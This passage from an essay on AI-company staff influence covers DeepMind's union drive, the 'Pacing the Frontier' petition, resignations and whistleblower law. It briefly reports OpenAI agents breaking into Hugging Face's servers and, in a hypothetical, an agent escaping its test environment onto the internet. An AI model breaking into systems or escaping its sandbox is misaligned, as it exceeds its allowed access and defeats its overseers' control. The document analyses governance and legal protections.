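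Recognition means that an employer accepts a union as the body that bargains for a group of staff. DeepMind refused voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through Acas, the public body that mediates British employment disputes, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The union expected those talks to lead to the ballot that staff are now waiting for.

A separate union, Prospect, is recruiting across Google's whole UK workforce of more than 7,000. On 2 November, Google agreed to let it speak to staff in the company's offices and online. A new law had taken effect the Friday before, giving unions a right to enter workplaces and exposing employers who keep refusing to fines of up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect had signed a similar agreement with Meta in September. Both companies would probably have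 had to let the union in eventually, so the law deserves most of the credit. Access restores some of what organisers lost when Google closed the mailing lists. But Prospect still has to sign up enough members to seek recognition, and Google has no duty to bargain with it until it is recognised.

DeepMind's organisers have asked for an end to military uses of the company's AI, an independent ethics body, and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. A union that wins recognition through the British statutory procedure can require the employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over demands like these. DeepMind has taken this line from the start. In May, it turned down what it described as a request to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports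 that the company now argues staff can't negotiate over which contracts or technologies they work on.

DeepMind is broadly right about what the law would require it to discuss, but it can agree to discuss more. A union that has a say over pay could use that in bargaining, for example by accepting a smaller raise for its members in return for a right to refuse military projects.

The union could also call a strike, but British law protects strikers only when a dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or how work is divided among staff. A strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract might not be protected. A strike for each engineer's right to decline military work would be more likely to qualify, because it concerns the terms of the engineers' own jobs.

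It is uncertain how much a strike would hurt. Liguori, who helped with the union campaign before resigning, made the same point as Belfield about constant maintenance and told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes". DeepMind hasn't laid anyone off in years and worries about losing people, which suggests that she is right for now. One employee wanted to unionise quickly, before the company could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable too. However, Steinhorn's sources all support the union, and the newsletter's publisher, The Worker Agency, campaigns for workers.

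In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has campaigned since 2021, but it lacks the recognition that would require Google to bargain with it. Only 3.7 percent of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10 percent of all workers. High pay and stock options are part of the reason. American law requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products they sell or to whom. An American union at an AI company would therefore face much the same limit as DeepMind's.

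### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

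The statement's signers asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to have the means to slow down, such as a reliable way to check that every company had done so, before anyone needed them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

AI staff asked the US for a way to pace AI, and 1,134 of them joined the request on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 didn't, according to a copy of the list posted that evening (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day the total was 1,224. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort (Allwork.Space, 2026).

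Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared the number of signers on the first evening with each company's headcount on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

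The 1.9 percent figure for Google is unreliable because it appears to use DeepMind's headcount alone, while the signers included people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's true share must therefore be lower. The 199 signers were about 0.1 percent of Alphabet's whole workforce.

The list was much stronger among senior leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, along with co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon; and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies. Meta declined to comment, according to a CNN report carried by ABC7 Los Angeles, *Employees at the world’s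 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Endorsing the request put almost no burden on the companies, because it asked the government to act and committed no company to anything. The large burden would come later, if governments built the tools and then used them. OpenAI also wasn't giving way when it endorsed the petition, because it had helped shape the language, as Altman told reporters on 29 July (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

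The statement's careful wording probably explains much of its support, because someone could sign without believing that AI should slow down now or that it might kill everyone. thezvi considers this a masterly compromise between how strong a letter is and how many important people will sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about human extinction from AI, thought the statement was still "softpedaling" the danger. Both are describing the same trade-off, in which a weaker request attracts more signatures, but each signature is weaker evidence of what the signer would support when slowing down requires sacrifices.

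The statement let employees at competing companies see that they agreed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A researcher at Google might already have suspected that researchers at OpenAI were worried, but now they could all see the names and knew that their bosses could see them too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for coordination without waiting for the government.

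### From the petition to a delayed training run

Amodei took up the subject in an essay in September. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (how reliably its models do what people intend). It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

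The delay is a larger concession than anything the petition asked of a company, but its effect on the world may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated in its December response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that delaying the training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay, and the announcement does not bind its competitors.

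The July petition, which drew 1,134 signatures, may not have caused the delay of a model in November. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. Amodei signed the petition himself, and he and his co-founders control the company's votes, so staff did not have to persuade a reluctant leader. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI had also paused some of its training before the petition came out, but Altman attributed that to the Hugging Face breach.

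Comparing the companies doesn't show whether staff pressure worked. Anthropic had the highest share of signers and announced the longest delay. Staff pressure could explain this, but so could Anthropic's leaders being more worried than those at rival companies. Such leaders would hire people who shared their worry, sign the petition themselves, make it safe for employees to sign, and then delay the model.

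The share of anonymous signatures suggests that employees felt safer signing a letter their leaders had also signed. About 24 percent of first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, compared with roughly half of the early signers of "We Will Not Be Divided", who were opposing a contract their employers might want. The comparison is rough because "We Will Not Be Divided" drew signers from different companies and faced a more dangerous opponent, the Pentagon.

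Staff may still have made the delay easier. A chief executive who postpones a model has to worry that researchers will leave for a company that is still training one, and the 546 signatures offer some reassurance that many of them would accept a slower pace. The petition also provided a shared word, "pacing", for something less alarming than a pause. These effects are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for them so far. Internal documents showing that Anthropic planned to train on schedule until employees objected would be much better evidence.

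Based on public information, staff deserve more credit for ending Google's part in Maven than for Anthropic's delay. Maven was a much smaller matter, but Google's leaders gave up a contract they wanted. A good test of staff influence over the pace of development would be a company whose leaders want to train a model on schedule but wait because employees object, and no such case is publicly known.

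The companies also couldn't deliver what the petition asked for, because that was up to the US government. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in the two months before the petition appeared, the Trump administration had suspended two of Anthropic's models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. So the government could already hold up a single American model, but the signers wanted something that could slow every leading company at once, including those in China.

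### Whether staff should have this influence

One objection to these letters is that nobody elected the people who sign them. Many signers are rich and most work in a few cities, yet their decisions could affect everyone. The objection is strongest over military contracts, because voters choose a government to run defence policy. Fortune reported that during the dispute over the Pentagon's terms, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He seemed to be criticising Anthropic, but the same complaint applies to employees who want Google to refuse to work with the Pentagon.

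The signers may not speak for their colleagues either. About 96 percent of the staff in Trask's count had not signed "Pacing the Frontier" that evening. Presumably some disagreed with it, some hadn't seen it and some were afraid to sign, but a petition doesn't show how many were in each group. Employees who own stock in a leading company could also profit from rules that keep its competitors from catching up, even if they sincerely want those rules for safety.

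The usual reply is that staff see the risks first. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else. There is some evidence for this in reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach, when no regulator or journalist could have known about the problem.

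This is a good argument for listening to staff about whether a model is under control, but a weaker one for letting them decide where the company sells it. In their April letter to Pichai, Google's employees wrote that, as people working on AI, they knew that these systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. They know unusually well how often Gemini makes mistakes, and the Pentagon should want to hear about it. But how much power a government should have is a political question, on which AI engineers have no more authority than people in other jobs.

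Employees don't need a mandate to refuse work themselves. The nine engineers who wouldn't build an air gap were deciding about their own labour, and Google was free to find someone else. Staff who ask a company to turn away a customer are trying to decide for everyone who works there, so they should expect to give better reasons. "Pacing the Frontier" is the easiest of these campaigns to defend on democratic grounds, because it asked a government to prepare and left the government to decide whether to slow anything down. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed it, wrote that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes and that the public needs far more information to make them.

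The objection that employees are unelected also applies to executives. If staff say nothing, the decision whether Google sells AI to the Pentagon is left to Pichai and his board, who are also unelected. Anyone who thinks such decisions belong to voters should want laws about them. Until those laws exist, an employee who objects to an executive's choice isn't taking the decision away from the public.

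Staff accused of not representing their colleagues could respond by holding a secret ballot in which people can vote no. DeepMind's London office is about to hold one on whether to have a union, but nobody has yet asked everyone there whether they want to do work for the Pentagon.

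## Resigning, speaking publicly and reporting to authorities

Employees who have raised a concern with managers, safety reviewers and colleagues without success can still resign, speak publicly or report the company to an authority. If they resign, they give up unvested stock and access to the evidence. If they criticise the company publicly while still working there, they will probably be dismissed and lose the same stock. If they report it to an authority, they may lose nothing as long as their names stay secret, but the report does little good unless someone at the authority has the power and the interest to act.

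People who go public about AI safety often resign first. A resignation with a public explanation combines exit and voice, which Hirschman mostly treated as alternatives. A company that fears the explanation has a reason to pay the departing employee to stay silent.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who didn't sign within 60 days stood to lose their vested equity. OpenAI also controlled the occasional sales that were the only way to turn that equity into cash, so it could stop former employees from selling theirs.

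Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo said this was about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on 17 May 2024. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and Altman's signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

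If Altman was right that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, it had little need to, because employees only had to believe it would. But the secrecy was fragile, because anyone who refused to sign was free to describe the arrangement. Few people could have afforded to refuse. An employee with the same equity as Kokotajlo and a large mortgage might have agreed with him and signed anyway.

The agreements may also have broken the law. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities. According to his office, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, then wrote to Altman about allegedly illegal non-disclosure agreements.

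### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
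2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will let them raise these concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

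No leading AI company appears to have adopted all four. Companies have made the most progress on the first. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, and Anthropic promised in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy not to let non-disparagement clauses stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anthropic had its own reason to make that promise, because a co-founder had acknowledged in July that some of its severance agreements contained such clauses. But Meta was still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement in 2026.

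OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all offer anonymous reporting, which meets part of the second principle. But the reports go to the company, whereas the letter asked for a channel that also reached regulators and an independent organisation. The third principle depends on what a company considers a trade secret, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 has left its staff unsure what counts as one.

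Companies have stronger reasons to resist the fourth principle than any of the others. It would require them to tolerate a leak whenever the leaker sincerely thought that other processes had failed, and a published description of how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. The signers accepted part of this objection. They agreed that employees should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. That leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate. A company that wanted to adopt the principle could let an outside body decide, rather than the leaker or the executive whose conduct is in question.

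### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon called the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, rather than fake. He said that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build this technology.

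Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He was giving his own opinion, but senior employees rarely confirm a departing colleague's main charge in public, and Anthropic's staff could see that he had done so under his own name.

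David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public in early October with an essay in The Atlantic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), had led the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

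Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable, and pointed to the Hugging Face breach (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), relaying TechCrunch). He wanted AI companies to meet standards similar to those of a nuclear power plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

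That reply doesn't really answer Robinson's objection, which was that the improvements come after the failures. A better defence of OpenAI's approach is that nobody can foresee everything millions of users will do with a model, so some flaws will appear only after release. This defence works for flaws that do limited damage, but not when the first failure is too large to learn from, which is why nobody runs a reactor by waiting for failures and then fixing them.

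Neither resignation has clearly changed a company's decision. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions Robinson's essay alongside OpenAI's delay of a model over safety concerns. But on 29 September, four days before the essay appeared, the newsletter Transformer was already discussing OpenAI's decision to scrap that model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Robinson may have made the same argument inside the company, but no public evidence connects him to the decision. There is also no known link between Coxon's departure and the training delay that Anthropic announced 12 weeks later.

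The resignations got people's attention. AFP (2026) reported in mid-September that fears about AI had intensified in recent weeks as workers from major companies resigned with warnings. Coxon's departure also prompted Hubinger's admission. The admission is probably more useful to a legislator than the resignation, because Hubinger still works at the company and can't be dismissed as a disgruntled former employee.

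### Whether to leave or stay

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who trained some of the industry's researchers, took up Coxon's case a month later. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also admits that he once believed whatever let him keep doing the work he loved, and suspects that others are doing the same.

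Bengio quotes Coxon as saying that the colleagues who stayed had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as possible. If that is accurate, it weakens the usual case for staying, which is that worried employees can change what the company does from inside. Employees who keep quiet and work carefully may still be useful, but they do little to push the company to change.

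Bengio concedes that staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. They can test a model before anyone else sees it, and can sometimes stop a bad idea with one conversation. If they resign, their replacements may be less worried than they were. Resigning is also hard to reverse, and a researcher who leaves has no say in later training runs.

Much of the disagreement about resigning concerns who, if anyone, would fill the vacant post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher catches ten serious flaws a year, a replacement would catch seven, and the original researcher could prevent four by working for a nonprofit. If the company hires the replacement, 11 flaws a year are prevented instead of ten, but if it never fills the post, only four are.

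The reasons for and against resigning are different for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. If nobody can replace such a researcher, their departure slows the company down, which is what a worried researcher wants. But if a new hire and a few AI agents can do the work within a month, leaving changes almost nothing except the researcher's conscience and freedom to speak. So the case for leaving is stronger for people who build capabilities than for people who test them, at least while testers can still get their results to someone who will act on them.

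The case for staying would be stronger if dated records showed safety staff reversing a decision that executives had already made, or if there were proof that teams became less careful after worried members left. The case for leaving would be stronger if there were evidence that companies quickly refill safety posts with equally worried people, or that they adopt methods developed outside. If outside evaluators embedded in a company can see most of what employees see and publish more of it, employees lose an important reason to stay.

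So far, departures have had their clearest effects on contracts and proposed laws. OpenAI rewrote its exit terms within a week in 2024. Senators who proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers in 2025 cited restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason (Office of Senator Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). There is much less evidence that departures slow development.

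Bengio also has a stake in the argument because he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. His essay is partly meant to recruit for it and similar groups. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work. At an assumed cost of $1 million a year for each researcher, that would pay about 40 people for five years if none of it went to computers. He says LawZero has a plan to raise billions more. It would need that money to hire large numbers of departing employees.

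### What the law protects in December 2026

In most of the United States, a company can dismiss an employee for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect someone whose private employer objects to an interview they gave. Whistleblower laws make exceptions for certain people who report certain kinds of problems to certain recipients. The table compares the main laws.

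| Law | Status | Covers contractors? | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Covers harm to the economy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Only a catastrophic one | No |
| California's general whistleblower law | In force | Not the self-employed | No | Only if someone broke a law |
| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 | Yes | Generally no | Only through a breach of the Act |
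| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not by itself |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force, mainly at listed companies | Often, through the contractor's own staff | No | Only if it involves fraud, such as misleading investors |
| Dodd-Frank Act | In force | Uncertain for retaliation; anyone can earn a reward | No | Only through a breach of securities law |
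| National Labor Relations Act | In force | Not the self-employed | Only as a working condition | Only staff's own pay and jobs |
| US defence contracting law | In force | Subcontractors' employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Not by itself |

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first American law written to protect people who report frontier AI risks. Its special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Robinson's work on safety reports might well have qualified. Coxon worked on pretraining and might not have been covered, even though he was closer than most people to what he was warning about. The definition excludes contractors. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers, but Governor Gavin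 Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety if it comes from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Lost wages don't count as property damage.

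Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high, and for reports of danger I agree. But SB 53 also protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the company has broken SB 53, however small the danger. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who can point to a test in the framework that the company missed doesn't have to prove that 50 people might die.

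The report can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Journalists aren't on the list. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. The monthly updates partly make up for the lack of a deadline in OpenAI's own policy.

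An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and, if they win, to make the company pay their legal fees. The rule on proof may help more. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a case from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the outcome of a dispute like this can depend on who bears the burden of proof.

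Employees outside SB 53's narrow definition can rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects almost any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of law to the government or to a manager with power to investigate. The test for retaliation is the same as under SB 53. But the general law covers only reports of suspected illegal conduct, and many dangerous things an AI company could do are still legal.

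New York's Labor Law is one of the few state laws that go further. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety," even when nobody has broken a law. An engineer in Manhattan can therefore have more protection than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. For the most capable general-purpose models, these duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act.

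The directive covers far more people than SB 53. Employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, shareholders, and people who work for contractors and suppliers can qualify, whether or not their job involves safety. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information was true and concerned a breach. They can report inside the company or directly to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has an anonymous channel for such reports. An organisation that receives a report should acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months.

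The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, which American law rarely does. Usually the person must have reported to an authority first and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would retaliate or ignore them. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had another reason. Each member state sets its own penalties and compensation.

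The directive protects a report of economic harm only if the harm involves a breach of the law. An employee who reports that a model will put half of Europe's translators out of work hasn't reported a breach. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes serious harm to "society as a whole", so someone could argue that a company broke the law by refusing to assess a foreseeable economic collapse, but that argument is untested. The directive also may not help staff in California much. They can report a breach in Europe to the AI Office, but a European court may have no power to reverse a dismissal under an American contract.

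The directive doesn't cover DeepMind's London staff, because Britain has left the EU. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law is being broken, as long as they reasonably believe that the danger exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. It also covers agency workers and some contractors. In Britain too, reports of economic harm are protected only if they concern a breach of the law.

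### The federal bill

In May 2025, Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which has a companion bill in the House. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, explains that the Act would protect people who report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Ordinary job losses would not fit any of these categories. Someone who warned that an AI agent could bring down the banking system might be able to argue that this was a danger to national security.

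The bill covers current employees, former employees and independent contractors, whether or not they work on safety. They could report to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor. A company could not make them waive these rights in a contract or force their claims into private arbitration. Someone who won a claim would get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

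The Senate bill was still in committee in mid-2026. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

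Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, could remove some protection. The draft, released in June, contains its own whistleblower rules, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws. Whether SB 53's protections would survive depends on the final wording. By contrast, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws.

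Those three bills could help whistleblowers even without a section on whistleblowing. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, which would give employees an expert body to report to. The bills would also make more unsafe conduct illegal, which would widen the protection that staff already have under laws such as California's when they report a breach of the law.

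### Investors, working conditions and defence contracts

Some older laws written for other purposes also protect AI staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, bars listed companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders or a breach of SEC rules. Employees can report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic came under this law when it listed its shares in November. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law also covers employees of a listed company's private contractors, and in 2024 that an employee doesn't have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

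A safety problem counts as fraud only if the company misled investors about it. If a company tells shareholders that it tests every model before release, and an employee knows that it skipped the tests, the employee may have evidence of fraud. If the company never mentioned testing, skipping the tests is bad practice but not fraud.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also applies to securities fraud at private companies such as OpenAI. Employees who face retaliation can recover double back pay, but only if they had already reported to the SEC in writing. If a whistleblower's information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency, which was the basis of the 2024 complaint about OpenAI.

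The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their own pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. The protection sometimes covers speaking to the press. Managers and the self-employed are excluded. A group of engineers would probably be protected if they protested that AI agents will replace them, but probably not if they protested that the agents will replace clerks at an insurance company, because the clerks' jobs are not part of the engineers' own working conditions.

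Commentators on AI often overlook another law that applies to companies with Pentagon contracts. It protects contractors' and subcontractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain officials, including members of Congress, inspectors general and the company's own investigators. This existing standard is close to the one in Grassley's AI bill. It is less clear how closely the danger must relate to the defence contract. The U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), which passed that chamber in May, would replace "employee" in this law with the broader "protected individual". The bill was on the House's list for 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

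A separate federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official if the only purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists.

### One report under these laws

Imagine an engineer in San Francisco who maintains the computers on which a large, listed AI company trains its models. The engineer's job doesn't involve assessing safety, and the company has no defence contracts. In November the engineer discovers that:

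- a new agent twice got out of its test environment and onto the open internet, without harming anyone
- the company skipped a test that its published safety framework requires
- managers shelved an internal forecast that the agent would eliminate 200,000 insurance jobs

The engineer reports all of this to California's attorney general, and the company fires them.

The engineer has the strongest case when reporting the skipped test. SB 53's own whistleblower protection doesn't cover someone in this job, but California's general whistleblower law protects the report because breaking the published framework violates SB 53. The engineer might also have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley if the company had told investors that it always completes these tests and the report had also gone to a supervisor or a federal body such as the SEC.

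The engineer probably wouldn't be legally protected for disclosing the escapes. The agent didn't break into anyone's systems, and it isn't obvious that the company broke any law. SB 53 would protect a colleague on the safety team, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the escapes revealed a catastrophic risk. The engineer would have a stronger claim in New York, or in San Francisco if Congress had passed Grassley's bill, but in both cases they would need to show a substantial and specific danger, and two harmless escapes might not be enough.

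None of these laws protects the engineer for reporting the forecast, because it describes a lawful product that works. It also contains no sign that investors have lost anything, since a product that can replace 200,000 people is probably worth a lot of money.

California law would not protect a self-employed contractor who found the same three things, even for reporting the skipped test. Probably none of the American laws would protect a data labeller in Nairobi. An employee in Berlin could report the skipped test to the AI Office if skipping it also breached the AI Act, and could take it to a newspaper if the authorities did nothing for three months. The engineer in San Francisco could be fired and sued for giving the newspaper the same documents.

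Sending everything in one report would also let the company argue that it fired the engineer for disclosing the confidential forecast and would have done so even without any mention of the test. The company would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

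## Writing commitments that staff can hold a company to

The San Francisco engineer had a strong case about the skipped test only because the company had published a safety framework that required the test. Without the framework, the engineer could have argued that the test was a good idea, and managers could have disagreed. A formal commitment is a company's published or legally recorded promise about how it will act. It gives people without votes something to appeal to besides their own judgement.

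### How a published promise helps

Suppose a company gives its safety team five days to test a new model. One tester thinks the job needs ten days, another thinks thirty, and a third has no firm view. Managers can fairly reply that even the experts disagree. If the company has promised fifteen days, the testers can all ask for fifteen instead of arguing about the right number. A colleague in sales who knows nothing about biology can join them, because it takes no expertise to see that the company gave fewer days than it promised.

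Breaking a public promise also hurts a company more than changing a private plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that recruits people with a promise should expect to lose some of them when it breaks that promise. Amodei's account is favorable to his own company, but it fits what Belfield found about scarce talent.

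The extra cost of breaking a promise may still be too small to change a company's decision. In the earlier example of 60 employees, the delay they wanted would cost $200 million, against an expected loss of $30 million from resignations. If the company had promised the extra testing, and breaking that promise tripled the chance of resignation, the expected loss would rise to $90 million. That is still less than the cost of the delay, so managers who cared only about money would break the promise.

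### Six features of a checkable commitment

Staff can use a promise much more easily if it has:

1. a specific trigger, which is the event that brings the promise into force, such as a test score or a release
2. an observable action, which people can see the company take or fail to take
3. a date by which the company must act
4. a named decision-maker, so that nobody can assume the decision belonged to someone else
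5. a rule for amendment, covering how much notice the company must give and whether changes apply to models already in training
6. a channel for reporting breaches to someone other than the person responsible for them

A promise with all six can still be unambitious, but at least everyone can see how little it requires.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute means processing power, which AI researchers need for almost every experiment.

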